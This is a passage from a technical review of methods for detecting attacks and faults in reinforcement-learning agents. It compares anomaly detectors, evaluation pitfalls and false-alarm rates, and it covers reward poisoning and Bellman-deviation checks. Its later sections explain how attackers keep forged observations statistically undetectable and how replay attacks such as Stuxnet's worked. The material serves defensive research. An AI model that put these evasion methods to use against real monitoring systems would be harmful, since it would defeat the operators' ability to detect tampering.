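These results suggest that how a detector processes its prediction errors matters more than how complex its model is. The plain forward-error detector and the forward-only version of ACTI each use one network to predict the next state, but the plain detector's AUROC was 0.911 and ACTI's was about 0.960. The ACTI version scales its errors by their normal size and correlations, compares them with errors at the same step of clean runs, and averages them. PEDM's ensemble improved AUROC by only 0.006 over the plain detector, although it took about 350 times as long to score each transition. Since PEDM scores each transition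 separately, some of ACTI's lead over it probably comes from averaging.

Knowing the action improves detection only slightly on average, but it helped much more in at least one case. In an additional test, the researchers delayed the lunar lander's readings, which made only the recorded action wrong. ACTI had an AUROC of 0.52 without actions and about 0.68 with them. The same fault in Breakout produced a much smaller difference, 0.66 against 0.68.

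### Scores that rise without an attack

The normal rise in prediction errors late in a run can also distort a test that compares scores before and after an attack begins. In the invented example below, an attack begins at step 167 and adds 0.3 to every later score.

| Step | Score in a clean run | Score in the attacked run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 300 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
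| 450 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

In the attacked run, both late scores are higher than both early ones, so comparing steps within the run gives an AUROC of 1.0. The clean run also gives 1.0 if someone labels its last two steps as attacked. A detector can therefore do well on this test by telling late steps from early ones, whether or not an attack has occurred.

Matched-time evaluation compares the attacked run's late scores with those of a clean run that has the same random seed. The attacked scores of 2.1 and 2.7 exceed the clean scores of 1.8 and 2.4 in three of the four pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. If the attack had no effect, the two sets of scores would be identical and the AUROC would correctly be 0.5.

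In this example the attack raised the score at both steps, but the AUROC is below 1 because the attacked score of 2.1 at step 300 is lower than the clean score at step 450. Normal drift no longer causes false detections, but it still makes real attacks harder to detect. This is why ACTI benefits from using a separate normal value for each step even when the researchers evaluate it at matched times.

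The effect on real detectors can be large. In the July study, Mittag and colleagues tested a detector that measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart. Its average AUROC was 0.90 when they compared steps within each run and 0.54 when they used matched times. It still scored 0.81 on clean runs with invented attack labels, so most of its apparent performance came from drift. PEDM's AUROC fell less, from 0.935 to 0.874.

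In the November study, eight of the fifteen detectors, including PEDM and ACTI, significantly distinguished late steps from early ones in completely clean runs. Drift can also distort conclusions about why a detector works. Mittag and colleagues found that knowing the action added about 0.09 to the AUROC in a pilot with one policy and comparisons within runs. With matched times and ten policies per environment, the gain was 0.010.

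Comparing attacked and clean runs at matched times is a way to test a detector, but a defender cannot do this on a working robot because there is no clean copy of the current run. The nearest substitute is to set separate normal values for each step, which requires runs that start in similar conditions and follow a similar course. This does not suit a warehouse robot that works all day, because what it does at a given step varies too much.

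A matched-time score can also reflect the consequences of a fault instead of the fault itself. When an actuator sticks, the robot soon goes somewhere it would not have gone in the clean run. In the July study, a detector that measures how rare each state is did best on the lunar lander's stuck actuator, with an AUROC of 0.919. It responded to the lander's unusual state rather than to the motor's failure to follow a command, so its alarm is useful only if the agent can still recover.

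### Detectors without a dynamics model

Some disturbances leave each transition looking normal but change the pattern over several steps. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a smudge on a camera lens, which causes a series of related errors. They argue that detectors based on one-step prediction will often miss such errors.

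Their own detector, DEXTER, takes the last ten readings of each state variable and calculates hundreds of statistics, such as the maximum, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive readings. An isolation forest then scores these statistics. It repeatedly splits clean data at random values, and an unusual example typically ends up alone after fewer splits than a normal one. DEXTER averages the scores over all the state variables.

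In the simplest test, the environment never changes and the agent receives only a single noisy reading. At a random moment, the noise Y changes from independent values to values that depend on the previous one:

Y_t = φY_{t−1} + ε_t

Here ε is fresh random noise and φ sets how strongly successive noise values are correlated. Nasvytis and colleagues tested φ = 0.95, changing only the correlation and keeping the size of the noise the same. DEXTER's AUROC was 0.89 and PEDM's was 0.51. The correlated noise violates the normal dynamics because each reading now depends on the one before. But PEDM scores only the distance between a reading and its predictions, and each reading still falls within the range of those predictions. A likelihood-ratio test designed for correlated noise could detect the change from the same transitions.

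PEDM did better when the fault had a strong immediate effect. For five severe faults in a pole-balancing task, such as altered commands and external pushes, its AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00, while DEXTER's was between 0.55 and 0.71. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors.

Their tests label the steps before a fault as clean and the later steps of the same run as abnormal, so normal drift over the run may have affected some of the results. Drift cannot explain the result for a single noisy reading, where nothing else changes during the run. The results for weak faults are less convincing. DEXTER's AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.76 for all ten combinations of task and weak fault, and in nine of the ten it fell when the fault became severe, although a stronger fault should normally be easier to detect. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute the weaker results on severe faults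 to the window of readings that DEXTER needs. Another possible reason is that much of the score for weak faults came from drift. Mittag and colleagues checked clean runs for this problem and found no significant drift in DEXTER's scores, but they used different environments.

Aljaafari and colleagues replaced DEXTER's hundreds of statistics with two. Their detector, DEEDEE, uses the average of the last ten readings and a measure of how similar the newest reading is to the other nine:

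similarity = s × exp(−d/σ²)

Here d is the sum of the squared differences between the newest reading and each earlier one, and s and σ are settings the designers choose. The average responds when readings shift to a new level, and the similarity responds when the pattern of movement changes. Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why DEEDEE can detect correlated noise without measuring correlation. A likely reason is that correlated readings tend to be close together, which makes d smaller.

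DEEDEE took about 2 seconds to train, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER. Its average AUROC was higher than DEXTER's by about 0.05 when correlated noise affected the readings and by about 0.09 when it affected the state itself. It had the same weakness with severe faults. On a robot-arm task called Reacher, it scored between 0.65 and 0.72, while PEDM scored at least 0.95 on four of the five faults.

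Some of these comparisons may also be misleading. On a second robot-arm task, Pusher, DEEDEE scored between 0.83 and 0.85 on nine of ten faults, whatever their type or severity. Such uniform scores could again be due to drift, because the tests use the same kind of labels as DEXTER's. The DEEDEE paper also lists DEXTER's scores for altered body mass in Reacher as 0.85 and 0.88, while Nasvytis and colleagues reported 0.71 and 0.73. The higher figures match DEXTER's scores for the same fault in Pusher, so they may be a copying error. With the original figures, the two detectors perform about equally well on that fault.

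The fifteen detectors in the November comparison included DEXTER but not DEEDEE. DEXTER's AUROC of 0.905 was close to that of plain forward error, but its average delay was 46 steps. It also took about 18 milliseconds to score a transition in a typical environment, while ACTI took less than 2 microseconds. The four faults tested were abrupt changes, not the correlated noise that DEXTER was built to detect, so this result does not show which approach is better in general.

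### False alarms when attacks are rare

A detector can have a low false-alarm rate per step and still produce mostly false alarms. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer networks. His example is a network that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. If the detector catches every intrusive record and wrongly flags one normal record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real.

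The same calculation applies to a robot. Let p be the share of steps that an attacker tampers with, d the share of tampered steps that the detector flags, and f the share of clean steps that it flags. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an alarm is real is

p × d / [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

Suppose the robot acts ten times a second for a week, taking 6,048,000 steps. A single ten-second attack affects 100 of those steps, and the detector flags 95 of them.

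| Clean steps flagged | False alarms per week | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 302,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 6,048 | 1.5% |
| 0.001% | 60 | 61% |

In their November tests, Mittag and colleagues set most detectors' thresholds so that about 5% of clean steps raised an alarm. That setting is useful for comparing detectors but far too sensitive for continuous use. The last two rows of the table are also optimistic, because a threshold high enough to flag so few clean steps would normally catch fewer than 95 of the 100 tampered ones.

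As with Danesh and Fern's detector, the measured delays may also be short partly because some false alarms happen to come soon after the change and are counted as detections. At a rate of 5%, independent false alarms come every 20 steps on average. Averaging over 20 steps makes false alarms cluster, which lengthens the typical wait for one, but some may still be counted as detections.

Axelsson expected a security officer who receives mostly false alarms to start ignoring all of them. A robot that stops automatically at each alarm would lose time instead, because a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would stop it about 860 times a day.

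A defender can react to fewer false alarms by waiting for several alarms close together. The attack in the example produces 95 alarms in ten seconds, while clean operation at a false alarm rate of 0.1% produces about one every 100 seconds. If the defender reacts only to five alarms within 100 steps, and false alarms are independent, a false reaction happens about once a year. In practice false alarms come in groups, for example whenever the robot enters an unfamiliar room, so the defender would have to measure how often such groups occur in long clean runs.

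### Faults and attackers

All the disturbances in these comparisons are faults that follow a fixed rule, and none adapts to the detector. In the November study, which uses simulators, they also start abruptly at a preset time. Three of the four common faults alter the stored readings after the run has finished, so the agent never acts on the false readings. Tests with these faults therefore leave out any harm or extra evidence that the agent's reaction would cause.

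An attacker can choose how strong the disturbance is. In the July study, Mittag and colleagues multiplied every movement of the lunar lander by a fixed factor. PEDM's AUROC was 0.927 when movements were 2.2 times their normal size, but only 0.608, not far above chance, when they were 15% larger.

An attacker can also choose the type of disturbance that a detector handles worst, and averages over several faults hide these weak points. When Mittag and colleagues altered the pendulum's dynamics only after one particular action, none of the fifteen detectors had an AUROC above 0.65. They excluded 15 of the 54 combinations of fault and environment, mostly because they could not control the fault's strength reliably, so the detectors may have other weak points in those combinations. Delayed readings and action-dependent dynamics, the two hardest faults to detect in the July study, were each excluded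 in four of the six environments.

An attacker who knows how the detector works can design false data to keep its score low. Nasvytis and colleagues warn about such attacks, and Aljaafari and colleagues propose adding them to future benchmarks, but neither group tested them.

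## Checking rewards and values when there is no model of the environment

Most of the detectors above look for unusual states or transitions, so an attacker who changes only the rewards can avoid them. A defender may still catch this attacker by comparing each reward with a known rule, earlier rewards for the same action, or the agent's learned values. Learned values can also expose false states, even if the defender has no model of the environment.

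### Altered rewards with normal transitions

*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) describes reward poisoning as replacing an MDP with one with the same transition dynamics but a different reward function. Suppose an attacker gives the cart a reward of 1 for driving backwards. The agent learns to drive backwards more often, which changes how often it visits each position, but a "back" command has the same effect as before.

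A defender who cannot recompute rewards from a known rule can compare the rewards received on repeated visits to the same state and action. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) does this for cases where a fault or an attacker randomly swaps some rewards for others. The agent treats the most common reward for each state and action as the true one. If driving forward at 40 cm has earned a reward of 0 eighteen times and 1 twice, the true reward is probably 0, and the signal is wrong about 10% of the time.

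This works only if the true reward is always the same. A slot machine that pays out on 10% of plays produces the same record as one that never pays out but whose reports an attacker changes to falsely show a payout 10% of the time.

An agent with random rewards can still limit the damage without detecting the attack. In *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, Maity and Mitra (2026) let an attacker replace a small share of rewards and next states with arbitrary values. Their algorithm collects the feedback for each state and action in batches and clips extreme values before averaging. In a simulated grid world, the attacker replaced between 0.1% and 1% of rewards with −1,000,000. The new algorithm's estimates stayed close to the true values, while those of ordinary Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning the values of actions, became badly wrong.

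Some error remains. For altered rewards, it grows with the square root of the altered share, so an attacker who alters four times as many rewards can double the error. No algorithm can improve on this rate. The guarantee also assumes that chance decides which steps the attacker can alter, and that the attacker chooses what to send at those steps.

Repeated visits do not help if the attacker alters a reward the same way every time. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) give the example of a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. They prove that an agent cannot learn the true rewards if it has to consider every possible reward function and every possible corruption. With rewards between 0 and 1, for any explanation of the observations, another fits equally well in which each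 true reward r is replaced by 1 − r, and a policy that does well under one explanation does badly under the other.

The problem arises partly because the robot learns the shower's reward only while standing in the shower. Everitt and colleagues propose letting the agent receive feedback about a state, such as a person's evaluation of it, while in other states. If reports from at most q states are false, a majority vote gives the true reward of any state with reports from more than 2q states. With two corrupt states, reports from five states are enough.

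An attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible may leave a different trace. Banihashem and colleagues study attackers who want a particular policy to beat all others by a fixed margin. Such an attacker stops changing rewards once the policy reaches that margin, so several other policies can end up behind by exactly the same amount. The researchers use these ties to work out what the true rewards could have been and to choose a safer policy. However, finding the ties requires knowing the transition dynamics, and an attacker can break the ties by changing some rewards slightly more than necessary.

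*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) notes earlier results showing that, even without a defence, an attacker with a limited budget sometimes cannot make the agent learn the policy they want.

### The Bellman deviation

Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Secure Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who sits between the agent and the environment. The attacker first watches the system and estimates its dynamics by counting transitions, then sends their own commands to the real system and answers the agent's commands with false states drawn from the estimate, so the agent is controlling a simulation. (A simpler attacker replays old recordings, which secret noise in the agent's actions can expose.) The agent's rewards follow the true reward function but depend on the false states, so they are no more independent a check than rewards the agent computes from its own observations. A reward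 from a source outside the attacker's control, such as a switch at the cart's dock, could conflict with the false states and expose them.

The agent has no model of the dynamics, but it has learned Q(s,a), the discounted reward it expects from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. V(s) is the largest Q(s,a) available in state s. The exact values satisfy the Bellman equation:

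Q(s,a) = Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) [r + γV(s')]

Moving everything to one side gives the Bellman deviation for a single transition:

d = Q(s,a) − r − γV(s')

If the values are exact and nobody is attacking, d averages zero over many visits to the same state and action. Apart from its sign, d is the temporal-difference error that many algorithms learn from. *DeepADMR* (2023) had already proposed monitoring this error to detect routing anomalies in mobile radio networks.

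For the cart at 49 cm, with γ = 0.9, Q(49, forward) is 0.989. A forward command has two possible results:

| Reported position | Reward | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50, at the dock | 1 | 0.989 − 1 = −0.011 |
| 49, after a slip | 0 | 0.989 − 0.9 × 0.989 = 0.099 |

The average deviation is zero when the cart slips at its normal rate of 10%, and 0.022 if it slips 30% of the time in the attacker's simulation.

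Rani and Franceschetti's method, Bellman Deviation Detection, keeps a separate average for every state and action. It ignores those with too few visits and raises an alarm if the largest remaining average, positive or negative, exceeds a limit. The paper does not specify how many visits are enough. The agent must have learned its values before the attack, because values learned from false data would agree with that data.

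### The alarm limit and the guarantee

The agent's values are never exact. If each Q(s,a) is wrong by at most ε, the error can shift the average deviation by up to ε through Q(s,a) and by up to γε through V(s'). Without an attack, the long-run average therefore stays within (1+γ)ε of zero, so the alarm limit is (1+γ)ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, the limit is 0.95.

An attack adds a shift, the value drift, which depends on the difference between the true dynamics P and the attacker's estimate P̂:

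drift(s,a) = Σ_s' [P(s'|s,a) − P̂(s'|s,a)] [r + γV(s')]

Errors in the agent's values can hide some of this drift. The table shows the possible long-run averages for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5.

| Drift | Long-run average deviation | Alarm at 0.95? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.95 to 0.95 | No |
| 1.5 | 0.55 to 2.45 | Possibly |
| 2.0 | 1.05 to 2.95 | Yes |

An alarm is certain once the drift exceeds twice the limit, here 1.9. Rani and Franceschetti therefore guarantee detection without false alarms, with a probability that approaches 1 as the data grow, if

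Φ_min > 2(1+γ)ε

where Φ_min is the smallest drift, ignoring signs, over all states and actions. They call this the information advantage condition, because it compares how well the agent knows its values with how well the attacker knows the dynamics.

They prove that the condition is necessary and sufficient for the guarantee when the agent may follow any policy. The smallest drift matters because a policy might use only the action the attacker predicts best. An agent that tries many actions can do better, since one large drift is enough to trigger the alarm. For example, it might try an action the attacker never saw it take.

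The smallest drift can easily be zero. If "stay" always leaves the cart where it is, an attacker who has seen the command used once at some position can predict its result there perfectly. The formal condition then fails, even if the attacker's errors about "forward" would make the attack detectable.

Meeting the condition can also require very accurate values. To guarantee that forward commands at 49 cm reveal the 30% slip rate, ε must be below 0.022/3.8, or about 0.006, when the values range from 0 to 1. With known dynamics, CUSUM needed only about 45 commands to detect the same change.

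The agent cannot check whether it has the advantage, because Φ_min depends on the true dynamics and on the attacker's estimate. The absence of an alarm therefore does not show that the system is safe. The agent also needs an upper bound on ε, which Rani and Franceschetti suggest estimating with bootstrap methods. If this bound is too low, errors in the agent's own values can cause false alarms.

### How much longer the agent has to learn

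The attacker and the agent both make smaller errors with experience. An attacker who has watched 30 forward commands from 49 cm typically misjudges the slip rate by about 5 percentage points, which produces a drift of about 0.006. After 3,000 commands, the typical drift is about 0.0006. To keep its advantage, the agent must also reduce its error tenfold, which takes about 100 times as much training.

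Rani and Franceschetti derive this proportionality for finite MDPs in general. If the attacker learns for t_b steps, the agent's required learning time grows as

t_a ∝ t_b (1+γ)²/(1−γ)³

The factor after t_b is about 9 for γ = 0.4 and 3,610 for γ = 0.9. The comparison is rough because the formula treats the spread of values between states as fixed, but it may grow with γ.

The proof also doesn't guarantee detection, because it shows that the attacker's error is usually no larger than a certain size, while a guarantee requires that the error is not much smaller. An attacker may, by luck, estimate the slip rate almost exactly. For a fixed chance of missing such an attacker, the required learning time still grows in proportion to t_b. But halving that chance means detecting a drift about half as large, which takes roughly four times as much training.

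Rani and Franceschetti also state that no detector can do better than this proportional growth. Their argument starts from the condition for their own detector, so it does not rule out a better detector of another kind. The claim is still plausible, because estimation errors on both sides normally shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data.

### The random-walk simulation

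Rani and Franceschetti tested the method on a line of 11 positions, numbered −5 to 5. The agent can try to step left, stay or step right. It lands on the intended position with probability 0.6, on each position one step away from it with probability 0.15, and on each position two steps away with probability 0.05. The reward is 5 at the centre and falls by 1 with each step away from it, to 0 at the ends. The discount factor is 0.4.

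The agent trained for five episodes of 1,000 steps each, and the attacker trained for one episode. In single runs, the largest average deviation stayed below the alarm limit when there was no attack and settled above it when there was. The researchers then varied both training times and ran 1,000 trials for each combination. Detection became more likely as the agent trained longer relative to the attacker, and a roughly straight line separated the combinations with high detection rates from those with low rates, as the theory predicts.

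This test favors the detector because the state space is tiny and the low discount factor makes accurate values easy to learn. The paper also calls the two end positions absorbing, which means the agent never leaves them. If the simulation works that way, an attacker who has seen an end position once can predict perfectly what happens there, so the smallest drift is zero and the formal condition fails. The successful detections would then have come from larger drifts elsewhere, which suggests that the condition is stricter than the detector needs in practice.

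### Late and intermittent attacks

The guarantee covers late attacks because the clean data eventually become a negligible part of the average, but this can take a long time. Suppose the drift for one action is 4, the alarm limit is 0.95, and the agent has taken the action 10,000 times before the attack. Ignoring noise and errors in the values, the average passes the limit only after about 3,100 more uses of the action. Averaging only the latest 1,000 deviations would reduce this to about 240 uses, but a shorter average is noisier and could raise more false alarms.

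For an attacker who switches on and off, Rani and Franceschetti multiply the smallest drift by ν, the long-run share of steps under attack:

νΦ_min > 2(1+γ)ε

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, an attacker who is active a quarter of the time is certain to be detected only if they cause a drift of more than 7.6. A single one-hour attack has a long-run share of zero, so the guarantee does not cover it, however much harm it does.

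Even a continuous attack can take a long time to detect. The researchers allow reward noise with infinite variance, which makes the result more general, but averages of such noise can converge very slowly.

### False dynamics that preserve the values

The Bellman deviation reduces each reported transition to one number, so different dynamics can produce the same average. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines two models as value equivalent if they give the same Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and value functions. The paper uses this definition to find simpler models for planning, but the definition also covers false dynamics that a value check cannot detect.

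The random walk is symmetric, so mirror-image positions, such as 2 and −2, have the same value. Suppose the agent steps right from the centre and the attacker reports the mirror image of every result. The reports then place the agent at −1 in 60% of cases instead of 5%. A test of the transitions would soon detect this, but the attack does not change the average Bellman deviation.

Such attacks do not require symmetry. For each position and action, the attacker chooses 11 probabilities that add up to 1, which leaves ten free choices. Keeping the average deviation at its normal value removes one, leaving up to nine. The attacker controls the real system separately, so it can be anywhere, and a drift of zero does not limit the harm.

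A defender could make this harder by learning values for several invented reward functions and checking the deviations for each. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and value functions shrinks the set of equivalent models until only the true dynamics remain. For the random walk, reaching that point could take about ten well-chosen value functions covering every action. The defender would then have learned roughly as much information as a model of the dynamics contains.

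An attacker who can also choose the rewards can evade this check more easily by reporting any state s' with the reward Q(s,a) − γV(s'), which makes the deviation exactly zero. The attacker needs a good estimate of the agent's values, and a defender who knows the reward function could detect the attack by recomputing the rewards.

### Beyond a finite table

The method needs enough visits to each state and action it checks. The cart usually passes 49 cm only once per run, so the average there gains samples slowly, even though slips at every other position would be evidence of the same change. A robot with 20 sensors, each with ten possible readings, has 10²⁰ states and may never visit the same one twice. Rani and Franceschetti leave to future work the large and continuous state spaces that require neural networks.

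Rani (2023), in *Secure Reinforcement Learning And The Detection of Man-In-The-Middle-Attacks*, had already extended the idea to continuous systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. This version averages the deviations across all states. Its condition again compares the agent's error with a measure of the attacker's modelling error, and Rani states that detection is guaranteed whenever the condition holds.

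The heated room is a counterexample. Its dynamics are x' = 0.9x + 0.1a plus noise, and for suitable costs the best policy is a = −x, which gives x' = 0.8x plus noise. If the attacker wrongly believes that x' = 0.85x + 0.05a plus the same noise, the agent's policy again gives x' = 0.8x plus noise, so the false readings follow exactly the same distribution as real ones. Rani's measure of the attacker's error is still positive, so an agent with accurate enough values would meet the condition but detect nothing.

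The proof fails because it assumes that the attacker's error always changes the expected value by at least a minimum amount. In fact, the error can raise the value for some state-action pairs, lower it for others, and leave it unchanged for those the agent normally uses. An agent in the heated room could expose this attacker by occasionally trying a different heater setting.

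## Attacks that keep what the agent sees statistically normal

The attacker who misjudged the heated room's dynamics went undetected only because the agent never tried an unusual heater setting. An attacker who knows the true dynamics can produce false readings that respond correctly to every setting. This possibility is the main objection to the idea that tampering shows up as an inconsistency with the dynamics.

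### From impossible moves to identical distributions

Franzmeyer, Henriques and colleagues (2022), in *Illusionary Attacks on Sequential Decision Makers and Countermeasures*, first illustrated the objection with an agent that walks across a small grid containing a goal and a cell of lava. An attacker who changes as little as possible falsifies a single reported position. The agent walks into the lava, but after one step forward the log shows a diagonal jump, which the rules do not allow. A subtler attacker shifts every reported position by the same amount from the start. The agent still ends up in the lava, but every reported move is legal.

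In a second version, the agent starts at random in the top-left or bottom-left cell. The attacker could not lure the agent into the lava from the top left without reporting an impossible move, so it falsified only the runs that started at the bottom left. If those runs appear to start at the top left, then all runs appear to start there. Because the two starts are equally likely, the chance of ten top-left starts in a row is about 1 in 1,000, so a defender who compared runs could notice.

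In their later paper, *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions. Let τ be the trajectory of observations and actions that the agent records, with probability P₀(τ) normally and P₁(τ) under attack. They call an attack ε-illusory if

KL(P₀(τ) ‖ P₁(τ)) ≤ ε

and perfect if the divergence is zero even though the attacker falsifies observations.

Under a perfect attack, every trajectory is exactly as likely as it would be without one. A detector that looks only at trajectories therefore raises an alarm equally often with or without the attack, so a detector with a 5% false alarm rate catches 5% of attacks. Collecting more trajectories does not help. If the KL divergence ε between the trajectory distributions with and without the attack is small but positive, a defender can eventually detect the attack with enough runs. When ε is 0.01 nats per run, the defender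 needs at least 265 runs to get both the false alarm rate and the miss rate down to 5%.

### The price of hiding

In the one-step example from *Illusory Attacks*, the environment starts in the first of two states with probability 1/3 and in the second with probability 2/3. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reverses the frequencies the agent sees. To hide, the attacker can instead misreport the first state every time and the second state half the time. The attacker then reports the second state in 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 of runs, which is how often the agent would see it without an attack.

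Franzmeyer and colleagues give the agent's expected return as 1 without an attack, 0 under the plain attack and 1/6 under the undetectable one. One set of rewards that gives these figures is 2 for the right action in the first state, 0.5 for the right action in the second, and 0 for a wrong action in either. Under the undetectable attack, the agent acts correctly only when the run starts in the second state and the report is true. This happens in a third of all runs, so the expected return is 1/3 × 0.5 = 1/6. The last row of the table uses the same rewards for an attacker who accepts a small risk.

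| Attack | Share of runs reported as "first" | Divergence per run | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| Always misreport both states | 0.67 | 0.231 | 0 |
| Misreport the second state 50% of the time | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Misreport the second state 60% of the time | 0.40 | 0.009 | 0.13 |

To detect attacks with 5% error rates, a defender needs at least 12 runs for the plain attack and about 280 for the one in the last row.

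The attacker can't lie in every run and stay hidden here, because the false reports have to balance. Each "second" that replaces a "first" needs a "first" that replaces a "second", and the first state comes up in only a third of runs. If the two states were equally likely, the attacker could lie every time without changing the frequencies.

### Forged observations and altered actions

The same idea works over many steps. Without an attack, the probability of a trajectory is a product of factors:

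P(o₀) × π(a₀|o₀) × P(o₁|o₀,a₀) × π(a₁|o₁) × …

An attacker can report false starting states with the normal frequencies, then draw each later false observation from the true dynamics, given the previous false observation and the agent's action. Each factor in the probability of the observed sequence keeps its normal value, so their product does too. The agent is controlling a simulation, while the real system receives actions meant for a different state.

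For example, suppose the cart starts equally often at 40 cm and at 60 cm, on either side of the dock at 50 cm. The attacker reports 40 as 60 and 60 as 40. When the agent drives forward from a reported 40, the log shows a normal arrival at the dock, but the cart actually started at 60 and is now at about 70.

This attack works even in a deterministic environment. The attacker can then choose only the first false observation, because the rules and the agent's actions determine all the later ones, but that is enough to mislead the agent. Random dynamics give the attacker more choice, because false outcomes can depend on the true state, as in the one-step example, as long as the agent receives them with the right frequencies.

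An attacker who alters only the actions does not have this freedom, because the agent sees how the real environment responded. In a deterministic environment, the first swapped action that changes the next state reveals the attack. Noise usually only delays detection.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also prove that any attack on an agent's observations is equivalent, for the agent, to some partially observable MDP without an attacker. An agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment therefore cannot treat odd dynamics as proof of tampering, because the environment might work that way.

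### Tests against a detector and human observers

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested these attacks on the same four simulated tasks as the earlier, size-limited ones: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), and moving each of two robots forward (HalfCheetah and Hopper). Their detector feeds PEDM's scores into CUSUM and flags about 3% of clean runs. The table gives the share of runs flagged, with the agent's average reward in brackets. The earlier attack and the ε-illusory attack could each change an observation by at most 0.2 on a normalised scale.

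| Task | No attack | Earlier attack | ε-illusory attack | Perfect attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3.2% (−189) | 100% (−1,387) | 3.6% (−980) | 3.0% (−1,205) |
| CartPole | 3.2% (500) | 100% (9) | 3.7% (11) | 3.1% (30) |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1% (2,595) | 100% (−1,644) | 0% (−241) | 2.9% (6) |
| Hopper | 2.8% (958) | 95.6% (−762) | 1.6% (−261) | 3.1% (679) |

With a limit of 0.05, the detector flagged 76% to 100% of runs under the earlier attack and at most 1.5% under the ε-illusory attack.

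The perfect attack's detection rates match those of clean runs, as the theory requires. It did the least harm in Hopper, where it reduced the agent's reward by 29%. The real and simulated robots probably start in nearly the same pose there, so commands meant for one also work for the other for a while.

The ε-illusory results are weaker evidence, because they show only that one detector, PEDM, failed, and PEDM is poor at noticing small, steady shifts. Franzmeyer and colleagues used the squared distance between each false observation and the one the true dynamics predict as a substitute for measuring the attacks' divergence. This distance can be small even when the frequencies are wrong. In HalfCheetah, the detector flagged none of the attacked runs but 3.1% of the clean ones, which suggests that the false observations were slightly too predictable. A detector that also looked for unusually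 low scores might have caught some of them.

Measuring the divergence directly would have been hard. Franzmeyer and colleagues note that the error of a standard estimate from N samples of d variables shrinks only as N^(−4/(4+d)). Halving the error takes 4 times as much data with 4 variables and 64 times as much with 20. A defender who tries to estimate the divergence from recorded runs has the same problem.

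The ten volunteers in the human study, all graduate-level students, also judged ε-illusory attacks. They watched 18 pendulum videos of 100 frames each and 24 CartPole videos of 10 frames each. They marked 81% to 83% of the videos of earlier attacks as suspicious, compared with 32% of the videos of ε-illusory attacks and 34% of the videos without an attack.

The study is too small to show that the ε-illusory videos looked exactly like the clean ones. The percentages are all multiples of 1/54 or 1/108, which fits nine participants and not ten, so each of the last two figures is probably based on 108 judgements. With so few, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The students also wrongly suspected a third of the clean videos, and ten frames give a viewer very little information.

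### What the attacker needs

To carry out a perfect attack, the attacker has to replace everything the agent observes, see the agent's actions, know the true transition dynamics and simulate them in real time. In the experiments, the attacker took the dynamics from the simulator. The method relied on starting states distributed symmetrically around a point, so that a mirror image of the true start was equally likely. The agent also could not see its true reward, which is common after deployment.

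Exact knowledge of the dynamics is probably the hardest of these to get for a physical system. In the heated room, suppose the attacker knows the formula but believes the noise has a standard deviation of 0.012 when it is actually 0.01. Each false reading gives the defender about 0.038 nats of evidence. If the defender accepts one false alarm per 1,000 steps, ln(T)/I is about 183 steps. The defender can use this evidence only if they know the noise better than the attacker does.

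### Independent sensors and authenticated messages

Indistinguishability applies only to the data the attacker controls, so a defender can detect the attack by adding data that the attacker can't reach. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this "realism feedback". Even an imperfect second sensor can be enough. In the one-step environment, a second sensor that identifies the state correctly 90% of the time would normally disagree with the first in 10% of runs. Under the otherwise undetectable attack, which falsifies two thirds of the first sensor's reports, the two would disagree in 63% of runs.

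The attacked channel can also contain details the attacker cannot change. In a larger grid from Franzmeyer and colleagues, an agent found its goal from two coloured landmarks. The attacker could move only the landmarks, and it learned to shift both in the same direction so that the agent stopped one cell away from the goal. This preserved the landmarks' positions relative to each other but changed their positions relative to the walls. The agent could have noticed the mismatch and navigated by the walls instead.

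Cryptography can protect the messages between a sensor and the agent. The sensor attaches a code that it calculates from the reading, the time and a secret key. Without the key, an attacker cannot produce a valid code for a false reading, and the timestamp exposes an old reading that is sent again. However, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues point out in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that an attacker can heat a thermometer, which will then send a false temperature with a valid code. An attacker who has taken over the sensor's software can also send false readings with valid codes.

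### Replayed readings

A replay attack can hide tampering without any knowledge of the dynamics. The attacker records genuine readings, then plays them back while interfering with the real system. Bruno Sinopoli, in an abstract for CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, compared this to intruders replaying old security video. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) describes how the Stuxnet worm used this method at Iran's uranium enrichment facility. Before each attack, the worm recorded 21 seconds of sensor values, which it then played in a loop while the centrifuges spun fast enough to break apart.

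A passive detector can catch a crude replay. The first recorded reading may not follow from the last genuine one, and a short loop repeats the same random noise exactly, which almost never happens naturally. An attacker can avoid both problems by using a long recording that starts from a state matching the current one. If the agent's command depends only on the latest reading, the replayed readings produce the same commands as before, so every transition in the log really happened. Weerakkody and colleagues note that, in this case, a passive detector eventually does no better than chance.

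### Secret variation in the commands

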